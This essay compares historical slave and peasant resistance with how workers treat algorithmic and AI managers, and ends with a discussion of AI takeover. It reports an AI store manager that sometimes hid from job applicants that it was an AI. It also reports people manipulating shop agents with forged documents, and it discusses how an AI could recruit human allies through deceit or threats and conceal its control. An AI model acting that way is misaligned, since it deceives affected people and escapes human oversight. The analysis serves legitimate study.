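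Threshold models are also hard to prove wrong, because after any revolt or failure to revolt, a theorist can find a set of thresholds that would have produced it. The models do show that people who don't revolt aren't necessarily content, but historians need other evidence to explain why slaves' thresholds for revolt were so high.

### The force against them

Genovese compared the revolts of Gabriel, Vesey and Turner with larger and more frequent ones in the Caribbean and South America, and looked to the slaves' culture to explain the difference. Johnson thought Genovese should have considered the balance of force first. Johnson argued that slaves in the United States faced a higher proportion of whites and a far larger country, and lived on smaller, more scattered holdings.

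In the American slave states in 1860, whites outnumbered slaves by about two to one, or about eight million to four million. In Saint-Domingue in 1789, nearly half a million slaves outnumbered about 30,000 whites by some sixteen to one. In Jamaica, slaves outnumbered whites by more than ten to one.

The size of slaveholdings mattered because rebels had to recruit faster than their enemies could gather. Rebels who captured a Jamaican sugar estate might find well over a hundred possible recruits in one place. Nat Turner's men went from farm to farm and picked up a few at a time, while the alarm spread ahead of them. Even if they had taken the whole county, the rest of Virginia and then the federal government would have sent more troops.

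Some of the American evidence fits Johnson's argument well. The revolt with the most rebels, in 1811, broke out in a Louisiana sugar district where slaves outnumbered whites. But slaves also greatly outnumbered whites in the rice districts of coastal South Carolina, which had no comparable revolt between the Stono Rebellion of 1739 and the Civil War. A local majority was evidently not enough when armed whites could come from elsewhere.

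Outnumbering their opponents didn't guarantee victory for slaves in the Caribbean either. The Jamaican authorities crushed the rebellion of 1831 within weeks and executed more than three hundred people. The slaves of Saint-Domingue, who had a huge majority, did win, but their opponents were also fighting each other. The French Revolution had divided the colony's free population, and Britain and Spain soon went to war with France and invaded.

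Whites in the South reminded slaves how unlikely a revolt was to succeed, even when none was under way. During what historians call revolt scares, they arrested, tortured and killed people over alleged plots, some of which may never have existed. Johnson compares this to a counterinsurgency campaign. He thinks it hard to argue that slaveholders ever won slaves' consent to their rule, or even tried to.

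Johnson also questions whether American slaves revolted as seldom as Genovese supposed. Slaves fought for their freedom in the American Revolution, in the Seminole Wars in Florida and in the Civil War, but historians do not classify these as slave revolts. He argues that if we admire generals for waiting until the enemy is divided, we should give slaves the same credit.

The Civil War is the best test of his argument. When the Union army came near, hundreds of thousands of slaves left, as we would expect if force had been holding them. Yet there was no general uprising on Confederate plantations, although many white men were away. The weakening of the masters' force explains why slaves acted when they did. Many more ran than rebelled partly because a runaway could become free even if nobody else ran. Slaves farther from the army could also see that it might reach them eventually, so they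 had good reason not to start a revolt that local whites could still crush.

### Whether small victories prevented large ones

Genovese knew that slaves resisted constantly. In Johnson's summary, he argued that masters had persuaded them to see slavery as a set of personal duties, in which the slave owed work and the master owed food, shelter and protection. A slave who thought his master had failed in these duties might slow down, pretend to be ill, burn a barn or even kill an overseer, but he was fighting over one man's conduct on one plantation. Genovese called much of this resistance a form of "accommodation" and the worst of it "pathetic nihilism." He thought such resistance strengthened the slaveholders' authority by keeping conflict local and using up energy that might have gone into revolution.

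A quarrel could stay local. For example, a woman might hide in the woods after a whipping and come back when her owner promised to restrain the overseer. She would have gained something valuable, but only as a favor from her owner, and slaves on the next farm would be no better off. She might also be less willing to risk her life in a revolt, now that she had better treatment to lose.

The claim about energy is more doubtful. People usually support it with Frederick Douglass's remark about Christmas holidays as safety valves. He described how slaveholders encouraged their slaves to get drunk and how the slaveholders bet on which slave could drink the most whiskey. After several days of this, slaves went back to the fields feeling that if this was freedom, it was hardly worth having. Douglass was sure that abolishing the holidays would immediately cause an insurrection.

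Nobody tested this prediction, and the Jamaican rebellion began two days after Christmas, when slaves had time to meet and talk. Douglass was also describing a release that masters provided for their own purposes, so stealing a master's hogs may not have calmed slaves in the same way.

Frederick Douglass was an exceptional man, but his own life suggests that defiance can lead to further resistance instead of using up the energy for it. In August 1834, after months of whippings, he fought the slave-breaker Edward Covey for about two hours, and Covey never whipped him again. Douglass wrote that the fight revived a desire for freedom that had almost died. On his next farm he ran a secret school, where he came to know the friends with whom he planned an escape in 1836.

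Johnson's reply to Genovese generalizes from cases like this. He thought the trust slaves built through small offenses prepared them for larger ones, and that when masters responded with whips and patrols, they showed that their talk of mutual duty was false. Runaways then carried their scars and stories north, where they helped create the alliance that eventually ended slavery. He agreed with Genovese that small acts were very different from revolts, and disputed only the claim that they made revolts less likely.

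Ideally we would compare plantations. Those with the most theft and slow work should have produced the fewest rebels if Genovese was right about energy, and more if Johnson was right. The records are far too poor for this, because slaves hid both theft and plots. A cruder comparison favors Johnson. Caribbean slaves also stole, shirked and ran to the woods, and they revolted more often than American slaves, so these habits can't have been much of an obstacle to revolt.

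Some historians have looked for a middle position. Schiller cites Christopher Morris's view that everyday resistance sometimes let masters and slaves use each other for their own ends. That seems right for the woman in the woods, who gets a milder overseer while her owner gets a worker back. Her bargain may make slavery run more smoothly for a time, but it doesn't show that she would refuse a good chance to escape.

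### How much the resisters wanted

Most resisters may never have wanted to overthrow anyone. In the preface to *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott wrote that subordinate classes usually care less about changing the state or the law than about "working the system," a phrase he borrowed from Eric Hobsbawm. He also warned against romanticizing everyday resistance, which he thought was unlikely to affect exploitation more than marginally.

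Scott's figures from Sedaka support his argument. *Everyday forms of peasant resistance*, an article based on his fieldwork there, records every theft of rice he heard about in the main season of 1979–80. Thieves took fourteen sacks of threshed rice from the fields overnight, worth M$532 (Malaysian dollars) in all, and a smaller number from houses, barns and drying mats. A single combine harvester cost nearly M$200,000. The thefts alarmed the large farmers but made very little difference to who owned the land or took the profits.

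Grain-hiding or desertion sometimes helped change a government's policy. These cases differed from most everyday resistance largely in scale, since the governments lost grain or soldiers from whole provinces. Even then, the people who hid grain or deserted were mostly trying to eat or get home.

People may also have modest aims because they have little chance of achieving more. Smallholders in Sedaka never brought up land reform with Scott, but nearly all of them were enthusiastic when he raised it. They often suggested a limit of ten *relong*, or about seven acres, which they thought enough for a comfortable living. Neither political party had ever proposed land reform, so the smallholders tried to get a decent tenancy instead.

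People can make a revolution without having revolutionary aims. Scott argued in his 1989 essay that the rank and file of revolutionary movements seldom have such aims. The Russian deserters of 1917 are an example. Limited aims may explain why resisters rarely planned an overthrow, but not why their acts so rarely led to one.

Peasants also had reason to be wary of revolution. The new government has usually been stronger than the old one and better at taking grain from them. Cochrane's *Revisiting Scott's (1985) Weapons of the Weak* quotes a passage near the end of the book in which Scott admits to pessimism about revolution. He wrote that if a revolution can't deliver even the "petty amenities and minor humanities" its supporters fought for, there isn't much to be said for whatever else it achieves. But Scott was writing with hindsight that the peasants who burned manor houses in 1789 didn't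 have.

### The attempt to stop the combine harvester

The campaign against combine harvesters was the nearest thing to open collective defiance in Sedaka. The machines had taken away two-thirds of the paid work open to the poor, and by 1980 they were cutting about 80 percent of the region's rice. Income from wage labor in rice had fallen by nearly half. The poor had also lost their gleanings, because the combines ground up the stalks that workers used to leave behind.

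People across the region had been attacking combine harvesters since small trials of the machines in 1970. They threw batteries into irrigation ditches, put sand and mud in fuel tanks, and jammed stones and wire into the moving parts. One group woke a watchman sleeping in a combine, told him to climb down, and burned it. The saboteurs worked at night, their neighbors claimed to know nothing when the police came, and no one was prosecuted. In one village, threats kept the machines out for three seasons.

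The women of Sedaka resisted in a more organized way. They had lost roughly half their seasonal earnings, but farmers still needed them to transplant rice seedlings by hand. Three of their five work groups decided to boycott farmers who had used a combine the previous season. The other two did not join but refused to take the boycotted work.

Even this boycott was quiet. The women made their unhappiness known through intermediaries. When the irrigated season of 1977 began, they said they were too busy to come just yet, rather than refusing anyone's work. About a dozen farmers had used the combine, so the women could put them off and still earn wages from the rest. Those farmers watched their seedlings grow too old while the neighboring fields were planted, and worried that the crop would not ripen before the authorities shut off the water.

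After more than two weeks, six large farmers, with nearly seventy acres between them, let it be known that they were arranging for transplanters from outside. The women feared losing the work for good, and the boycott collapsed as each group sent word that it would start within days. Three of the farmers canceled their outside workers, but the other three went ahead. One of those who went ahead, Haji Salim, used his political connections to bring in a gang from Thailand, and was still doing so every season when Scott wrote.

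The villagers had cooperated fairly well, since no group in Sedaka broke the boycott until the outsiders were on their way. The women failed because the farmers could replace them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a local group charges a farmer $100 to transplant a field, outsiders charge $130, and harvesting by combine saves him $50. The boycott costs him at most $30, so he is still $20 ahead if he keeps using the machine. The women could have won only if outsiders had been much more expensive or had refused to come.

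The other explanations apply here too, but not equally well. The women's aims were hardly limited, because they were trying to stop a major change in rice farming. Force mattered as a background threat. The police had an internal security branch that watched for political activity, and the authorities arrested many opposition figures when people demonstrated for a higher rice price in the state capital in early 1980. Villagers told Scott that they kept quiet partly because they feared arrest.

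Dependence on richer villagers for work and help probably kept more poor villagers quiet than the police did. Hassan, a poor man whose rich employer had underpaid him, said he hadn't complained because "when I'm sick or need work, I may have to ask him again." Landlords had also raised rents and dismissed tenants a few at a time, so each victim just seemed unlucky. Many villagers also had mixed interests. Some smallholders, for example, needed wages but hired combine harvesters to get their own crop in quickly.

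The resistance slowed the adoption of combine harvesters. Five years after the machines arrived, five or six farmers in Sedaka still hired people to harvest some or all of their rice, and said that their neighbors needed the work. Scott thought gossip about farmers who always used the combine had influenced their decision to hire. A few more seasons of wages mattered to families who had barely enough to live on.

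But the women's bargaining power was disappearing. By 1980 farmers were sowing nearly half the area by scattering seed, which required no transplanting and produced a crop that combines could easily harvest. Farmers no longer had to argue with the poor over wages, and as they needed less labor, they gave fewer feasts and less charity. Scott observed that the new profits depended "far less on exploiting the poor than on ignoring and replacing them."

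Foot-dragging gives workers leverage only while someone still depends on their labor. Slaves had this grim advantage because a planter had paid for them and needed their work, so he lost money whenever they slowed down. A Sedaka farmer who had hired a combine lost nothing if the women he no longer employed as harvesters worked slowly or didn't work at all.

### When people stop hiding

Scott thought people could rebel without first changing their minds. French peasants in 1788 were not discussing the manor houses they would burn in 1789, but he expected that anyone listening to them in private would have heard opinions of the nobility that fitted what they did once they had the opportunity. An opportunity might come from outside, through a lost war or a collapse in trade, or from the resisters themselves, if they had quietly weakened the government's finances or army.

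When people test what they may say in public and find that nobody punishes them, others join in. In a revolution, they may openly declare the entire hidden transcript.

Romania is a clear modern example. On December 21, 1989, its Communist ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, addressed a mass rally in Bucharest. Officials had brought many workers from their factories to applaud him, but some of the crowd began to jeer, and the whole country heard it on live television. Viewers learned that other people were willing to jeer, and they saw Ceaușescu falter. The next day the army changed sides and he fled.

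The jeering alone would not have removed Ceaușescu. Protesters had already been fighting his troops in Timișoara for several days, and the Soviet Union had let other Communist governments in Eastern Europe fall that autumn. Romanians therefore had new reasons to think resistance might succeed, and they learned almost at once that many others agreed.

Cases like this suggest that most of the explanations fit together. Force makes open defiance dangerous, so people join only if they expect many others to. Because everyone hides their opinions, people can't easily tell how many others would join, and in the meantime they ask for things they might get. A small concession can keep them asking for a while, which is consistent with Genovese's point about local quarrels.

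His claim that small acts use up the energy for revolt fits the evidence much less well. Even Nat Turner's case is hard to reconcile with it, because Turner ran away from an overseer about ten years before his rebellion, stayed in the woods for thirty days, and then came back voluntarily.

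## How people behave when an algorithm or an AI manages their work

Modern workplaces can help us find out whether people treat a manager differently when it isn't human. We can learn little from them about how slaves weighed their choices, because a wage worker can quit and usually risks nothing worse than dismissal for working slowly.

### Andon Market

The fullest case so far is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened it in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and ran the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

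Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed people by phone and sometimes offered work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, because it thought that telling them would put good ones off. One applicant negotiated the pay up from $21 to $24 an hour. The workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their wages. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

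Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook after seeing a security camera still of an employee using a phone during a slow hour. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said this felt "dystopian."

Luna was much less strict about attendance. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna's handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and said repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But Luna had lost track of the handbook. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing coverage of Andon Labs' post, says that Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals and took no action on the other eleven. In one case, the worker was alone on the shift and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The same worker bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions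 and left the shop floor without permission.

Andon Labs' staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna found the handbook but at first proposed only a verbal caution. Staff then told it that the worker had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna went back over the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

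Published accounts disagree about the warnings. The Next Web and HRKatha (2026) both describe repeated warnings and extra training over several months. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, says Luna let every late shift pass without a warning. Andon Labs' post suggests that the worker did get one, since the staff told Luna so, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports that they told it about earlier warnings. It is less clear who gave them. Luna proposed a verbal caution next, which it would hardly have done if it remembered issuing a written warning, so it had either forgotten the warning or never given it. TechFeed adds that in an earlier post Andon Labs counted 27 unexcused late arrivals at this shop and its Stockholm café, for which its AI managers had issued no warnings.

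There is no evidence that the lateness was resistance. As with a slave's broken hoe, the record shows what happened but not why, and here there is a simpler explanation. For months the worker lost nothing by coming in late, because the pay was guaranteed and the manager seldom reacted. Anyone who disliked early mornings could have fallen into the habit without resenting Luna.

A colleague told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna, the AI manager, "a damn near non-entity." The other worker's dismissal didn't bother him because he had found that worker unreliable and strange. He was more worried that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, however, quotes other workers who called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting."

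### Whether other models would have fired the worker

Andon Labs replayed the case three times on each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. After someone on social media predicted that the older GPT-4o would be too soft to fire anyone, the company tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20 percent of runs.

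Each model was run only three times, so one that recommends dismissal half the time has a one in eight chance of recommending it in every run and the same chance of never recommending it. The trend across models is more informative than any single model's score, but all of it comes from one worker's file. The replays also began after a human had assembled the evidence, and the models were asked to consider firing the worker, so they don't test whether a model would consider it unprompted, which Luna failed to do.

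The models were even more lenient about hiring. When Luna looked for a replacement, one applicant had several warning signs, including many short jobs. The models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays. After Andon Labs reminded them what had gone wrong with the last employee, they proposed checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna couldn't reach any references, but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and then recommended hiring them. The models also recommended hiring at this point in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant would have been hired if Andon Labs hadn't insisted on at least one reference.

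Petersson expects this softness to fade. He told reporters that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals." If he is right, how people behave under the easy conditions at Andon Market is a poor guide to how they will behave under later AI managers, because workers will then have more to lose and more reason to hide what they do.

### Mockery and ordinary friction

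Mona, another of Andon Labs' agents, managed the baristas at the Stockholm café. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays some of its mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame."

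Slaves told stories about foolish masters in the quarters, where their own masters couldn't hear them. The baristas mocked their manager in public, which suggests that they didn't expect to be punished. They also corrected Mona about the eggs. Workers who wanted to hurt the business could have put the eggs in the oven as instructed, then blamed the instruction for the damage.

Much of the delay at these businesses came from failed systems and missing authorization, not from anyone's attitude. In June 2026, John Torous and Jill Noorily, two staff members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy mugs at Andon Market. Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop wasn't authorized to take cash, cards or an app payment. A customer could easily have mistaken this for foot-dragging. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory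 instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which a Claude agent named Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees. Anthropic's report on the first phase describes how they talked Claudius into giving them discount codes over the messaging app Slack, and how some then got it to reduce its prices after the sale. After one person jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius began stocking metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. When an employee asked why it gave a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

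The second phase used a better model with tools for tracking stock and costs. According to The Next Web, weekly losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic still found the model naive about contracts and impostors.

Late in 2025, an AI agent ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Over more than 140 messages, one journalist persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it gave its goods away. Andon Labs and Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. A reporter then produced forged board documents that stripped the new executive of its authority, and prices went back to zero. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt, having bought a PlayStation and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the reporters had "systematically manipulated" it.

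These people weren't subordinates, and their hosts wanted them to find weaknesses. Few of them would have shown a human shopkeeper forged documents to get a free snack, but they were playing a game. Their behavior therefore shows how much the agent would give up under pressure, not how often ordinary customers would pressure it.

### Whether people lie more to machines

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal, 2022) describes two controlled studies with 866 people. Participants tossed a coin ten times in private, knowing that some results would earn them money. Some participants reported their results to a person and others to a machine.

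Any one participant could have been lucky, so only a group's average could reveal lying. Honest people should report about five winning tosses out of ten. In a made-up example, if people who spoke to a person reported an average of 5.3 wins and those who dealt with a machine reported 5.9, the excess would be 0.3 in the first group and 0.9 in the second. In the actual experiment, people also cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine. Giving the machine human features such as a voice made no difference.

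People who reported to a human were especially reluctant to claim very lucky results, probably because they didn't want the listener to think they were lying. People worry about this less, or not at all, when they report to a machine. In the second study, participants could choose whether to report to a human or a machine, and the dishonest ones tended to prefer the machine.

This suggests that even workers with no grievance may find it easier to lie to an AI manager than to a human one, for example about a late bus or a stomach ache. But participants in the experiment dealt with the machine only once. An AI manager that compares this month's excuses with last month's might catch more lies than a person would, and its workers would presumably learn that. Employees also know that a human may read the record later.

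### What monitoring does to rule-breaking

If people lie more easily to a machine, an employer might answer by having the machine watch them. Studies disagree about whether this works.

Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) compared human and algorithmic surveillance in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*. In one experiment, people working in small groups thought up ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI supposedly watched and told them to do better. More than 30 percent of those under the AI criticized the surveillance, compared with about 7 percent of those under a human. The groups under the AI also produced fewer ideas. In another experiment, people objected less when they believed the AI was collecting information to help them improve rather than to judge them.

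Chase Thiel and colleagues reported in 2022 that monitoring can increase misconduct. In their survey of over a hundred American employees, those under surveillance were more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. Employers may monitor people more closely where they already steal, so the survey couldn't show whether monitoring caused the misconduct. The researchers then gave another two hundred people a task on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under surveillance. Those participants cheated more, possibly because they were also more inclined to hold the authority watching them responsible for how they themselves behaved.

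Evidence from real businesses points the other way. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by waiters. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Theft fell. Sales rose, by about 7 percent in an early version of the study, mostly because the same workers changed their behavior rather than because the thieves left.

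An older experiment explains some of the disagreement. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin and colleagues worked with a company whose callers raised money for charities and could claim bonuses for pledges that nobody had made. The company varied how much checking the callers thought it was doing and secretly tracked the actual number of false claims. Many callers cheated more when they believed checks had become rarer, as they would if they were simply weighing gain against risk. A substantial share didn't, and whether callers cheated more depended partly on how well they thought the employer treated them.

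The restaurant software could identify the waiter and the bill involved, so it raised the chance of punishment for one well-defined act. Thiel's participants heard only that someone was watching. A planter who weighed each picker's cotton also had evidence about individual workers, while occasionally riding past a field was closer to the monitoring in Thiel's study.

Across the literature, the average effects of electronic monitoring are small. A 2022 meta-analysis by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found a correlation of about 0.09 between monitoring and misbehavior at work, and practically none between monitoring and performance. The first correlation accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in misbehavior between workers. Large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in such averages, and the separate studies seem to show this.

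### Drivers and couriers

Ride-hailing and delivery companies have used software to assign work, set pay and discipline drivers for more than a decade, so drivers have had time to learn its patterns. They are usually independent contractors who can refuse a job or stop for the day, although many need the money too much to do either for long.

In Indonesia, motorcycle drivers install unofficial apps that report a false location. Rida Qadri, a researcher who studied the drivers, described in 2021 how a driver could appear to be outside a busy restaurant while waiting somewhere with shade and parking. Drivers share the apps and advice about them in chat groups. The dispatch software relies on the location the phone reports, so drivers can misreport where they are much more easily than they could to a foreman standing on the same street.

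American DoorDash couriers openly refused low-paying orders. By 2021 a Facebook group called #DeclineNow had about 14,000 members, who urged one another to turn down any delivery paying less than $7. When enough couriers decline an order, the software raises the pay for it. A courier near a busy restaurant might also earn more by refusing alone, whereas the women of Sedaka needed nearly everyone to hold out. For example, a $4 delivery that takes half an hour pays $8 an hour. If the courier declines it and waits ten minutes for an $8 delivery of the same length, they earn $12 an hour, including the wait. DoorDash discouraged refusals by giving privileges to couriers who accepted most of the orders it offered them.

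In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together for a minute or two several times a night. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers switched back on to collect them. These strikes were too short to cost anyone an evening's pay, and passengers paid the higher fares.

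Some tricks hurt other workers. In 2020 Bloomberg found that Amazon delivery drivers were hanging phones in trees outside its delivery stations and Whole Foods shops near Chicago. The dispatch software favored whoever was closest, even by a few feet, so a phone in a tree got jobs for a driver waiting farther away. Amazon's parcels were still delivered, but drivers without a phone in a tree lost jobs. Scott's definition of resistance would exclude this because the harm falls on fellow workers, just as it excludes a peasant who plows into his neighbor's field.

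Beating the software can even encourage people to keep working. Lindsey Cameron, who studied ride-hailing for seven years and drove for a company herself, found that drivers made a game of the work. Some tried to please the system and others to outwit it. Both groups felt skilled and in control, which encouraged them to keep driving under terms they hadn't set. Genovese thought small victories had a similar effect on slaves, but his argument is easier to accept for drivers because they are free to leave.

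Some people can challenge an algorithm openly instead of evading it. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that reverses vandalism on Wikipedia and sometimes overruled honest contributors. It was catching about 70 percent of the edits that people identified as vandalism. Editors argued with its developers during weeks of public debate about whether to approve it, and won tighter rules, limits on its authority and a formal way to appeal. Unlike Uber drivers, they were volunteers whom nobody could dismiss and whose approval the developers needed.

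### Surveys of AI rollouts

Office workers may also be resisting the AI tools their employers buy. The most quoted figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,600 American office workers, half of them executives. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, sponsored the survey and carried it out with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Of the employees, 31 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 41 percent of the younger ones.

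"Sabotage" is a strong word for much of what the survey counted, because it included declining to use the AI tools. Someone who ignores a chatbot may think it is useless, or may never have had any training. About one employee in ten reported something more deliberate, such as tampering with performance measures or producing poor work on purpose to make the AI look bad. Writer sells help with adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

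By contrast, a much larger survey found workers hiding their use of AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm that also sells advice on AI, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57 percent said they had concealed it and presented its output as their own. Almost half admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy. An employer who sees only the official figures might conclude that staff are refusing AI when many are using it secretly.

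Both surveys rely on what people were willing to tell a stranger about breaking rules. Some probably kept quiet and others may have exaggerated, so neither percentage is a good measure of how much work people withheld.

### Whether private talk stays private

Slaves who wanted to speak frankly went to a swamp or waited until the overseer had gone home. Office workers often complain to one another in Slack or Microsoft Teams, on systems their employer owns. Until recently, employers could store these messages but couldn't afford to read many of them. If a large company's staff send a million messages a day and each takes ten seconds to read, reading them all would take about 350 people working eight-hour days.

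Software removes most of the work of monitoring what employees write to each other. CNBC reported in February 2024 that Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and other large American companies were using a product from Aware to analyze employees' messages for changes in mood, as well as for harassment and other misconduct. Aware said it held data on about 20 billion interactions among more than three million employees. Its analytics tool showed the mood of groups without naming individuals, but a separate tool could identify people when a client investigated something.

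Even when an employer can afford to have software read every message, some complaints are hard to find. If one message in ten thousand concerns a plan to slow down work, a million messages contain 100 of them. Software that catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would find 90 real ones and flag nearly 10,000 innocent ones. A person or a better AI would still have to sort through them. Workers can also joke or use code, as slaves did with hymns about Canaan. But an employer who doesn't care much about proof can punish them anyway.

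Employers also watch screens and rooms. Luna could look at stills from the shop's camera, and according to The Next Web, a company called Skan AI raised $63 million to observe how office staff work and build agents that copy them. Workers observed in this way may be training their replacements. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 firms for a 2025 report and found that 90 percent of those in the United States used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79 percent across four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. These figures include simple scheduling programs, so they overstate how many firms read messages or watch screens.

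Some workers have used software to deceive the software that monitors them. In 2024 Wells Fargo, an American bank, dismissed more than a dozen employees for faking keyboard activity to look busy. Fake keystrokes, like the moving hoes an overseer saw as he rode past a field, look like work whether or not anything useful gets done.

Workers can move their conversations to personal phones, and many drivers and couriers have never had an office system to talk on. Employers have sometimes monitored these conversations too. In 2020 the news site Motherboard published internal documents showing that Amazon staff had collected posts from dozens of Facebook groups run by its delivery drivers, including closed ones, and noted any talk of strikes or protests. Amazon said that one of its teams had done this against company standards and had stopped.

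US law protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay and conditions with one another, but it doesn't protect independent contractors, which most drivers are. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover software that checks the text of an email for anger.

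## What small human frictions would do to an AI's goals

Luna's goal was to run a shop at a profit, and its workers had little reason to object. A more capable AI might pursue a goal that most people would oppose if they understood it. In the worst case, which researchers call "AI takeover," AI systems would seize so much power that people lost control of their own future. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, but still thinks we should ask what would follow if they did.

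An AI that tried to take over soon would need a lot of people. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate about how long this will remain true between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI. Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to keep the world's AI systems going, including those who mine the materials, make the chips and maintain the power plants. Lee agrees with her about the present but expects the dependence to last much longer than she does.

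### The argument from friction

The optimistic argument starts from an AI's dependence on human workers. Until it has enough good robots, it must get people to dig ore, repair power lines and unload trucks. People who dislike what it is doing can work slowly, pilfer materials and let mistakes pass, and the AI can't fully police them. Its plans therefore run late, cost more than it expected and sometimes fail. Even loyal workers add some friction, because they get tired and misread instructions.

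Adam Elkus comes close to making this argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He complains that in stories about AI takeover, only the humans run into difficulties, while the machine easily gets everyone to serve its goals. He takes the word "friction" from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, who used it for the many things that go wrong when an army carries out a plan. Elkus thinks other people are the greatest source of friction.

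His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with few advisers and relied on the secret services to judge how Ukrainians would react and to recruit collaborators. Informants misled spies, spies misled senior officers, and Putin heard what he wanted to hear. This is good evidence that people can badly mislead a ruler who depends on them. But Putin's bad information didn't stop him from invading, and the Ukrainians who halted the advance on Kyiv fought openly.

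Elkus also points to American health authorities, who failed to get much of the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those authorities had little power to punish anyone who refused, so an AI that could pay or threaten people would start from a stronger position.

He concedes that none of this decisively refutes the idea of a takeover. He relies on Clausewitz and doesn't mention Scott. Scott wrote about human rulers, so extending his theory to an AI with human workers is an untested inference.

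The argument applies only to an AI in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone," where it is capable enough to take over and rule people but not so capable that it gains nothing from their labor. He thinks AI may pass through this zone as it improves, but also that the zone may not exist, because any AI able to rule people might already be able to do without them.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions by different reasoning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. Most of the friction in that account comes from habit and caution rather than opposition. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti observes that factory workers can sabotage machines, truck drivers can strike and soldiers can mutiny, which limits how badly the powerful can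 treat everyone else. But Borretti expects people to lose this leverage as AI takes over their jobs. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave a similar warning about coups. A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but would need far fewer of them if AI could replace them.

### Whether an AI could find enough willing people

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) gives a standard reply to the claim that an AI without a body would be harmless. It argues that AI systems could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them better once the AIs were in charge. These allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would have trouble seeing that an AI controlled any of it.

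An AI that recruits this way can choose its helpers, whereas a planter had to work with the slaves he owned. If only one person in 100,000 would knowingly help an AI take over, that is still 80,000 people in a world of eight billion. Many of them would be incompetent or live in the wrong place, but the AI might not need all of them.

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical work. In her debate with Lee, she says it matters a lot whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand. If it needs only a few thousand, a small group of defectors or coerced workers might be enough.

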